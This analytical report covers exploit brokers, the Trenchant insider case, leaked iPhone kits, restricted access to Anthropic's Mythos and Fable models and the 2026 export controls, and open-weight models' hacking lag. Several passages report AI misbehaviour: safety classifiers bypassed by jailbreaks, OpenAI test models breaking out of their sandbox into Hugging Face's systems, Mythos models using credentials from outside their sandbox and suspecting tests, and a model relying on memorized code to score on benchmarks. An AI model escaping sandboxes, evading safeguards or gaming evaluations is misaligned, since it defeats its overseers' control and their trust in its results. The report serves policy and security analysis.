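Middlemen raise the price of an exploit as long as it stays secret. Participants in one of the Atlantic Council's discussions said that each broker in a chain adds 10% to 15%. At that rate, a $2 million exploit would cost between $2.7 million and $3 million after three brokers had resold it. The reseller that sold Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption bureau added nearly $1.5 million to the price.

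But a broker has a reason to sell the same exploit several times, since a second copy costs nothing to make. The interviewees mentioned this practice and said that once an investigator catches one customer and the software maker fixes the flaw, every other customer loses the exploit too. They also said that old tools become easier to detect and less effective as they keep circulating. DarkSword's overlapping users would fit a pattern of repeated sales, although no published evidence proves it.

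### The Trenchant insider

In his 2022 testimony, Scott-Railton said that at least one NSO employee had already stolen source code, and that a harmful leak of spyware technology was almost inevitable as the number of customers grew. Three months before that testimony, Peter Williams had begun selling exploits that belonged to Trenchant.

*Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) reports that Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency until the mid-2010s and then for one of the companies that became Trenchant. Trenchant sells only to the US government and selected allies. In April 2022 Williams used a false name to contact Operation Zero, a Russian broker that says it supplies buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. He stole and sold eight components over three years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former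 General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives some of the prices from the court documents. The first contract was for about $240,000, one in December 2023 was for $2 million, and the last, in June 2025, was for $500,000. The contracts totaled more than $4 million, or about $500,000 per component, and the executive is known to have received at least $1.3 million.

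The $2 million matched a reward that the broker had advertised publicly a few months earlier, so Operation Zero seems to have paid its usual rate rather than a lower price for stolen exploits. Williams gave it access to exploits that Trenchant would never have sold to it. He also agreed to keep some of them working, in one case for at least three months at $10,000 a month. The contracts generally spread the payment out and made part of it depend on whether the code still worked, so he bore part of the risk that a patch would disable it. Intellexa's one-year guarantee similarly protected its customers from part of that risk.

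Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams copied it to a portable drive and later removed anything that pointed to him or the company. In October 2024, two and a half years after he first approached the broker, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its software. The company put Williams, by then its general manager, in charge of the internal inquiry. He signed his last contract in June 2025, days before meeting the FBI to discuss the theft. He confessed later that summer when agents showed him their evidence.

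Williams put his employer's loss at $35 million, almost nine times what the contracts promised him. Zetter Zero Day notes that the basis for this figure is unclear, and Williams's lawyer complained of having too little time to question the company's claims. The figure is not an estimate of what it would cost another state to develop the same tools.

Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. The US Treasury says that Operation Zero resold tools from Williams to at least one unauthorised user. On the day Williams was sentenced in February 2026, the Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner and several associates, including a suspected member of the Trickbot criminal gang. The Treasury has not said that the gang received any of the exploits.

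Williams may have been the source of Coruna, but the evidence is circumstantial. He stole from the division that two former employees say helped to write it, he sold to a broker that serves the Russian government, and a suspected Russian group was using Coruna by the summer of 2025. However, the court records don't identify the eight components, and a second thief or a leak from a customer would explain the sightings equally well.

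The Atlantic Council recommends that governments require brokers and resellers to disclose their suppliers and owners, and that Britain and France certify those with good records. These measures could help a government avoid buying stolen exploits, but they would have done little to stop Williams, who used a false name and sold to a company with no interest in an American or British certificate.

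### What a copy is worth

Nobody can switch off a copy of Coruna the way a vendor can end a licence. Nobody could switch off a stolen copy of an AI model's weights either.

The first owner also bears nearly all of the development cost. Cole, quoted by Schneier on Security, says Coruna took millions of dollars to build. EternalBlue cost its later users nothing, because the Shadow Brokers had published it. Nobody has reported what Coruna's later users paid, so the claim that such tools become almost free is well supported for published exploits but only plausible for those sold through brokers. A broker can charge full price for a secret exploit, and markups push that price higher. The price should collapse once a patch is available, because the exploit then works on fewer phones, or once many people have the code, because more of them can supply it.

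Unlike a licensed customer, though, someone with a copied exploit gets no replacement when a patch breaks it. Coruna's newest entry exploit stopped working on updated iPhones in January 2024, and no later version has appeared in the attacks Google describes. Apple also released a fix for older iPhones that couldn't run the newest iOS.

Patches don't remove all of a kit's value, however. Some of Coruna's exploits for the later stages of an attack still worked on iOS versions that had already blocked its entry exploits. With a new entry exploit, their owner could have used them for a few more months. The techniques can stay useful for longer than the exploits, and Google warns that several groups now have advanced methods that they can combine with newly found flaws. Combining them takes skilled people, so this mostly benefits groups that were already capable.

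### Broad spread, or only unpatched devices?

These cases may make advanced hacking seem more widespread than it is. EternalBlue and Coruna did most of their known damage after fixes existed, so later users gained the ability to attack people who hadn't updated, a far weaker capability than the original owner had. Fixes for Coruna already existed at the time of the first attack Google saw.

DarkSword is only a partial exception. Google lists three of the flaws DarkSword exploited as zero-days when attackers used them. But every attack also needed two other flaws that were not zero-days, and Apple released fixes for both around the time of the first sighting. A fully updated iPhone was therefore probably safe for most or all of the period in question. The chain may have been more powerful in earlier attacks that nobody noticed.

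An old exploit kit is a poor substitute for a Pegasus licence if the attacker wants to spy on particular people, but it is an excellent tool for theft. Suppose that 5% of iPhones still run a version that Coruna can attack. A government with a list of 20 dissidents could expect to get into one of their phones, and perhaps not even that, because careful people are the most likely to have updated. Criminals who lure 100,000 iPhone owners to fake sites could get into 5,000 phones, and they don't care which ones.

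The attacks on Ukrainian websites fall somewhere in between. A spy service that wants information from anyone in a region, rather than from one particular official, can also settle for people with old phones. A government that wants to follow a known opponent would still need a vendor, so the leaked kits have probably changed little for it.

The Chinese criminals are the clearest example of a group that gained hacking tools it probably could not have built or licensed. Russia and North Korea could already attack computers, and PARS Defense's customers were already buying surveillance tools. Spyware vendors generally say they sell only to governments, so a gang that steals cryptocurrency would have had trouble getting Pegasus at any price. The kit it got contained five complete iPhone exploit chains, though the newest had stopped working on updated phones about two years earlier. Google does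 not report the number of victims, so it is impossible to say how much the gang stole with the kit.

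## Claude Mythos and Fable: access to an AI model whose weights are kept closed

Claude Mythos is a line of closed AI models from the American company Anthropic. Customers send requests to servers run by Anthropic or one of its cloud partners and never hold a copy of the model, whereas Coruna's users had copies of that tool. In June 2026 the US government put two of the company's newest models under export controls, and Anthropic cut off every customer in the world the same day.

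### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skills to its general ability to write and reason about code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance.

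The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

Anthropic expected other developers, including some who might not be careful, to have similar models soon. It wanted the people who maintain important software to find and fix flaws first, so it set up Project Glasswing to give them access. It hoped to offer models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous requests.

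This plan works only if repairs keep up with discoveries. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and the company said that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) says some participants reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all kinds between April and July. Anthropic did not say how serious these were or how many had a fix, so outsiders can't tell how much the head start improved security. A patch also protects only the people who install it, as EternalBlue showed.

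Defenders may now have less time to patch flaws after they are disclosed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) mentions a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

### Was the danger overstated?

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as powerful. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests and that no catastrophe had followed that model's release. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about writing exploits and finding flaws.

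For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The sceptics had relied partly on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the version partners received in April, and partly on tests where both models had scored close to the maximum.

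If the trend held, a typical leading model would have reached the same level around November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027. That is roughly how long Anthropic could keep the capability scarce by restricting its own model.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the April version on two cyber ranges. On the harder one, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. AISI concluded that the model could exploit systems with weak security, but had not yet tested it against hardened networks with active defenders. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend, but AISI could not say whether a new, faster trend had begun.

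The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch found that the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic alone. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners.

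Epoch thinks the model's advantage in this area is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which saves experts' time. For a government with few engineers, the ability to write exploits may matter more, because information about published flaws is free, and Hacking Team seems to have relied on outside suppliers for code to exploit them.

### Who got access, and at what price

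Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch of Glasswing, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits in total.

After that, participants would pay by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens it read and $125 per million it wrote, so a code review that read ten million tokens and wrote one million would cost $375. Almost any organisation that Anthropic gave access to could afford to use it.

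On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organisations, provided they met its security requirements. They included power, water, healthcare and communications providers in at least 15 countries. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so there is no public list of governments that asked for access or received it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those admitted.

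Some of the others had to lobby for a place. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of private requests before the June expansion. Glasswing had no Indian members at first, and the trade body Nasscom reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. According to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026), the June expansion included India, but Anthropic did not name the recipients.

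OpenAI's Daybreak programme also puts money and models into finding software flaws, and the company has a similar two-tier system for access. It vets the people and organisations that want to use its models for security work, and Axios reports that only vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners get unrestricted access. Two American companies were therefore deciding which foreign organisations could use the strongest models for cyber defence.

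### Fable 5: the same model behind a filter

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards included in Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public. Both cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, 60% less than Mythos Preview.

Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what Fable users ask and what the model answers. If a request appears to concern hacking, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers oversensitive so that a user who slightly evades them should still reach only relatively harmless material. As a result, they also catch many harmless requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days so it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

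It expected people to get past the classifiers sometimes, using techniques called jailbreaks. Most jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one kind of answer, while a universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of harmful ones. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

On a test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. The release therefore gave anyone who could defeat the filter access to a model at least as capable as the one Anthropic had withheld in April.

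### From release to recall and back

Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

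*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. This applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It said its other models remained available.

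Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and trained a new classifier. On Friday 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that selected organisations were regaining access to Mythos 5.

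OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. DW reports that the government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Tuesday 30 June, after 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to Anthropic's security commitments to give officials earlier access to important new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

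| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | general public | Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | no customers | no customers |
| 26–30 June | no customers | approved US organisations |
| from 1 July | general public | approved US organisations at first |

Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly for everyone else. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other American and international partners (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Foreign members of Glasswing therefore had to wait even though no licence requirement remained.

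### The security case and Anthropic's objection

The government had reason to take even a small bypass seriously, because only the safeguards kept the public from using Fable 5 as if it were Mythos 5. The letter cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would benefit. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave that concern a factual basis. A state-backed group had already used an ordinary Claude model to run an espionage campaign in 2025.

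Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. In its first statement, it said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic later added that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

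That is good evidence that these particular answers were harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique was, since it might have worked on more dangerous requests than the Amazon researchers tried. Anthropic says the technique did not unlock any ability unique to Mythos, and that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic is the only public source for both claims, and it wanted its product back on sale.

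The order also suited the problem poorly. Mythos 5 users did not need a jailbreak because Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards for them, yet they lost access too. An American criminal could have used the technique as easily as a foreign one. A nationality rule makes more sense if the main worry was foreign intelligence services, but a worldwide rule was far too broad for that purpose.

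Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases in the industry, because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to such jailbreaks.

Afterwards, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on added capability.

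### What was legally new

American export controls had previously covered AI through things a company could hand over, such as chips and source code. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added model weights. The Trump administration did not enforce that rule, but formally rescinded it, including its control on weights, only on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

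The June letter went much further. The Commerce Department treated foreign customers' remote use of Anthropic's models as an export, even though those customers received answers from the models and never had the weights. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.

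One of the two provisions cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, but the licence requirement covered every foreigner everywhere. Mayer Brown calls that unprecedented. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model. It warns that companies could breach such an order unintentionally, for example if an internal tool passed a foreign employee's question to the model.

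An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. The controls ended within weeks, so a court may never decide the question.

The November rule that ended the control on weights also restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant departure from the department's earlier advice on cloud computing. But the rule concerns chips and servers, so to restrict access to another model, the government would probably have to rely on a letter to one company again, with the same legal doubts.

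### The complaint from allied countries

The order made no exception for allies. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft paper from the University of Surrey in Britain that has not been peer reviewed, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) complain that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the country where the developer is based can withdraw it within days.

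Most countries can't solve this by training their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski say that the cost of the leading models grows two to three and a half times a year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running them. They suggest that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

The interruption in June probably did little damage. It was short, Anthropic's other models kept working, and Woodward and Rogoyski concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. But American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, which supports their larger point.

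### Access by December 2026

Anthropic replaced its invitation-only system with an open application process in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, each permitting different security work with the models. Glasswing members moved to a tier called Specialized Access. Another tier, Defense Access, permits tasks such as analysing vulnerabilities and malware and responding to break-ins. By the end of October, Anthropic had admitted Interact Software, which makes internal websites for companies, to Defense Access. Its admission shows how far access had spread beyond the operators of critical systems.

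Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. The code review that cost $375 with Mythos Preview would cost $120 at the price listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Who may use it | Price per million tokens read / written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | about 50 organisations, about 200 from June | $25 / $125 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Glasswing partners | $10 / $50 |
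| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | organisations that pass verification | $8 / $40 |

Some companies can use Mythos 5.2 without passing verification. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), business customers can run it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. They can use it to find vulnerabilities but don't get unrestricted use of the model. Unwire.hk reports that by 1 December, verified American public-sector security teams could also use Mythos 5.2 on a government version of Amazon's cloud.

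Anthropic now relies more on filters than on keeping strong models away from the public. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on the test of complete attacks. Opus 5.5, which anyone can use, scored 67.6% with its safeguards switched off. If the test has stayed the same since June, Opus 5.5's score is nearly twice that of Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners at the time. The filter on the public version of Opus 5.5 blocks most cybersecurity work, so ordinary customers can't use most of this ability unless they get past it.

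Anthropic has also loosened some filters. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. The company says the newer safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the newly allowed requests were harmless.

### How restrictions fail

No one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June, but Anthropic thinks someone eventually will. Attackers can also lie about what they are doing. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign convinced Claude that the work was defensive security testing. Lying is harder with the Mythos models, because Anthropic checks who is asking before it lifts the safeguards.

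Every new member also brings more employees who could misuse their access, as Peter Williams did at Trenchant, or lose control of an account. An insider at a Mythos customer could misuse the model but could not copy it onto a portable drive, and Anthropic would normally have 30 days of requests to examine. But some verified customers already had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their data. Anthropic lets them keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2 until a replacement monitoring system is ready, which makes any misuse of their accounts harder to investigate.

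Vetting users also does not stop a model from breaking out during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly.

Anthropic tests for similar behaviour in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks can only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier models to suspect it was being tested.

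Competitors can copy some of a closed model's abilities without getting its weights. They collect large numbers of its answers and train their own model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this with Claude. When its classifiers detect such an attempt on Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the competitor learns from a weaker model. If a competitor still collected enough of Fable 5's answers, it could release a model with some of the same skills and no safeguards, and Anthropic could not withdraw it.

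## Open-weight models: how far behind they are and what an attack run costs

How long Anthropic can keep its Mythos models' hacking skills scarce depends on how soon an open-weight model matches them. Most estimates by government testers in 2026 put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models. Those estimates are based on a handful of Chinese models, and the best closed models are still far ahead in long attacks on simulated networks.

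### How testers measure release-date lag

To measure release-date lag, a tester gives an open-weight model and a series of closed models the same tasks and the same token limit. The tester then finds the earliest closed model that scored about as well as the open-weight one and counts the months between the two releases.

How far behind open-weight models are depends partly on what counts as a release. The Beijing company Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If the lag is only four months, two weeks is more than a tenth of it. Closed models can also have more than one release date. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview on 7 April, but the general public had to wait until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. An open-weight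 model that matched Mythos Preview on 9 October would be six months behind counting from the first date and four counting from the second.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how much weaker an open-weight model is than the best closed model. A four-month lag means a small difference in capability when closed models are improving slowly, but a large one just after a jump like the one in April 2026.

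### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

In July 2026, AISI published Britain's first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI found that two models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

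On narrow tasks, the open-weight models were four to five months behind closed ones. AISI used 70 of these tasks, which test individual skills such as finding flaws, taking programs apart and breaking encryption. It rates 43 as suitable for someone with at most about three years of security experience, and eight as requiring ten years or more. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

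The lag was longer on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network, which nobody is defending. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

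DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. DeepSeek V4-Pro must therefore be more than seven months behind the best models on this range, so "4 to 7 months" describes GLM-5.2 better.

AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Refusals were not a serious obstacle, since DeepSeek V4-Pro only occasionally refused a narrow task and the testers got round this by asking again. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the results probably underestimate them slightly.

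The lag has probably shortened, but the evidence is weak. The two ranges overlap, the 2025 tests are unpublished, and the 2026 figure comes from only two models. One of those models did clearly better than the other, so a single strong release could account for most of the change.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it four months behind the frontier in hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from several tests into one score that accounts for task difficulty. A model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the weaker model succeeds half the time, the stronger one succeeds about 91% of the time. GLM-5.2 scored about as high as Opus 4.6 in hacking. In general ability it was level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a longer lag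 of six months.

By June, though, closed models had moved well beyond Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. For this comparison, CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that gave no sign of bad intent.

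### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was stronger than GLM-5.2. The British and American institutes tested it together shortly after its launch on 16 July 2026, before anyone could download the weights. Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Each AI model tested gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to write the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each of 16 abilities the exploit demonstrates, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

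In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, so almost all of its score came from the earlier stages. The best closed models achieved full code execution on about 20. Completing the earlier stages takes skill, but an attacker usually needs to run code on the target's machine to install an implant, and an exploit that only crashes the browser is of little use for that.

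The institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once, while the two best closed models had done so six and seven times out of ten.

Ten runs give only a rough idea of how reliable a model is. A model with a true success rate of 25% would have about a 24% chance of completing at most one run in a ten-run test, so Kimi K3 may be better than it looks. It is very unlikely to be as good as the best closed models, because a model with a true success rate of 60% would do that badly in only about one in 600 such tests. The comparison with GPT-5.5, released in April, is less clear. AISI had seen that model complete the range in three of ten attempts, and the difference between one and three could easily be chance. On this range, Kimi K3 might be as little as three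 months behind a closed model near the frontier in April, but well behind the closed models of its own month.

The closed models again ran without their filters, and Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The testers could run only a few of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than their estimates for other models.

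### GLM-5.3 and the autumn tests

By October there was better, though mixed, evidence on GLM-5.3. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems. Anthropic found that it produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. These results suggest that an open-weight developer had come close to the models responsible for the April jump. AISI had not been willing to predict this in July.

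Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers and governments, found a much wider gap in long attacks. It gave GLM-5.3 13 scenarios based on real incidents that required it to choose a route through a network, complete steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular used Z.ai's official release and that the model refused nothing. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The scenarios were not identical, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

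GLM-5.3's score of three out of 13 was still Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had solved none of the multi-stage scenarios, although Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes its technical depth on bounded tasks as comparable to that of closed models. Irregular first saw similar progress on the scenarios from closed models in December 2025, with GPT-5.2. If GLM-5.3 only matched GPT-5.2, it was about eight months behind on long attacks, twice the American estimate.

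Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. In another test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had added to open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model relied partly on code memorized from training. A model can find an added flaw by comparing the program with a memorized original, but this doesn't work for flaws that were already in the original. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code in the same way, so such scores are less informative for them as well as for Chinese models.

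In two other autumn tests, open-weight models scored as well as closed ones or better. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests whether models can trigger flaws in real open-source programs, and whether they can patch flaws when given a file that triggers them. In November, GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0%, Kimi K3 75.2% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 73.7%. The highest score was 80.4%. There are 60 tasks of one kind and 56 of the other, so luck could easily shift a score by four points, and the order of these three models means little.

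CyberBench counts refusals as failures, which greatly affects some closed models' scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.1% and spent about four minutes on a typical task, a third of the time GPT-6 Sol took, which suggests it often refused or gave up early. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% in its ordinary version and 74.6% in a version marked "CVP", presumably the one for customers of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

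The Israeli company A Security compared seven models as the engine of its AI system for exploiting flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reports that each model ran three times on web applications with planted flaws, working from the same 100 leads. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 averaged 86%, as did Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the five closed models.

Each application contained 14 flaws, so 93% and 86% correspond to 13 and 12 of them. One extra flaw is weak evidence that DeepSeek is better. A Security also left out the strongest closed models, including all of Anthropic's. One strength of the test is that the company built the applications specially for it, so no model could have seen them in training. The test shows that cheap open-weight models can do useful work inside a system that breaks an attack into small jobs, but it provides very little evidence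 of how far they are behind the frontier.

### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the computers in the company's research department. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy has much better security than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, has no route that its designers put there for the attacker to find.

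Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, after an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

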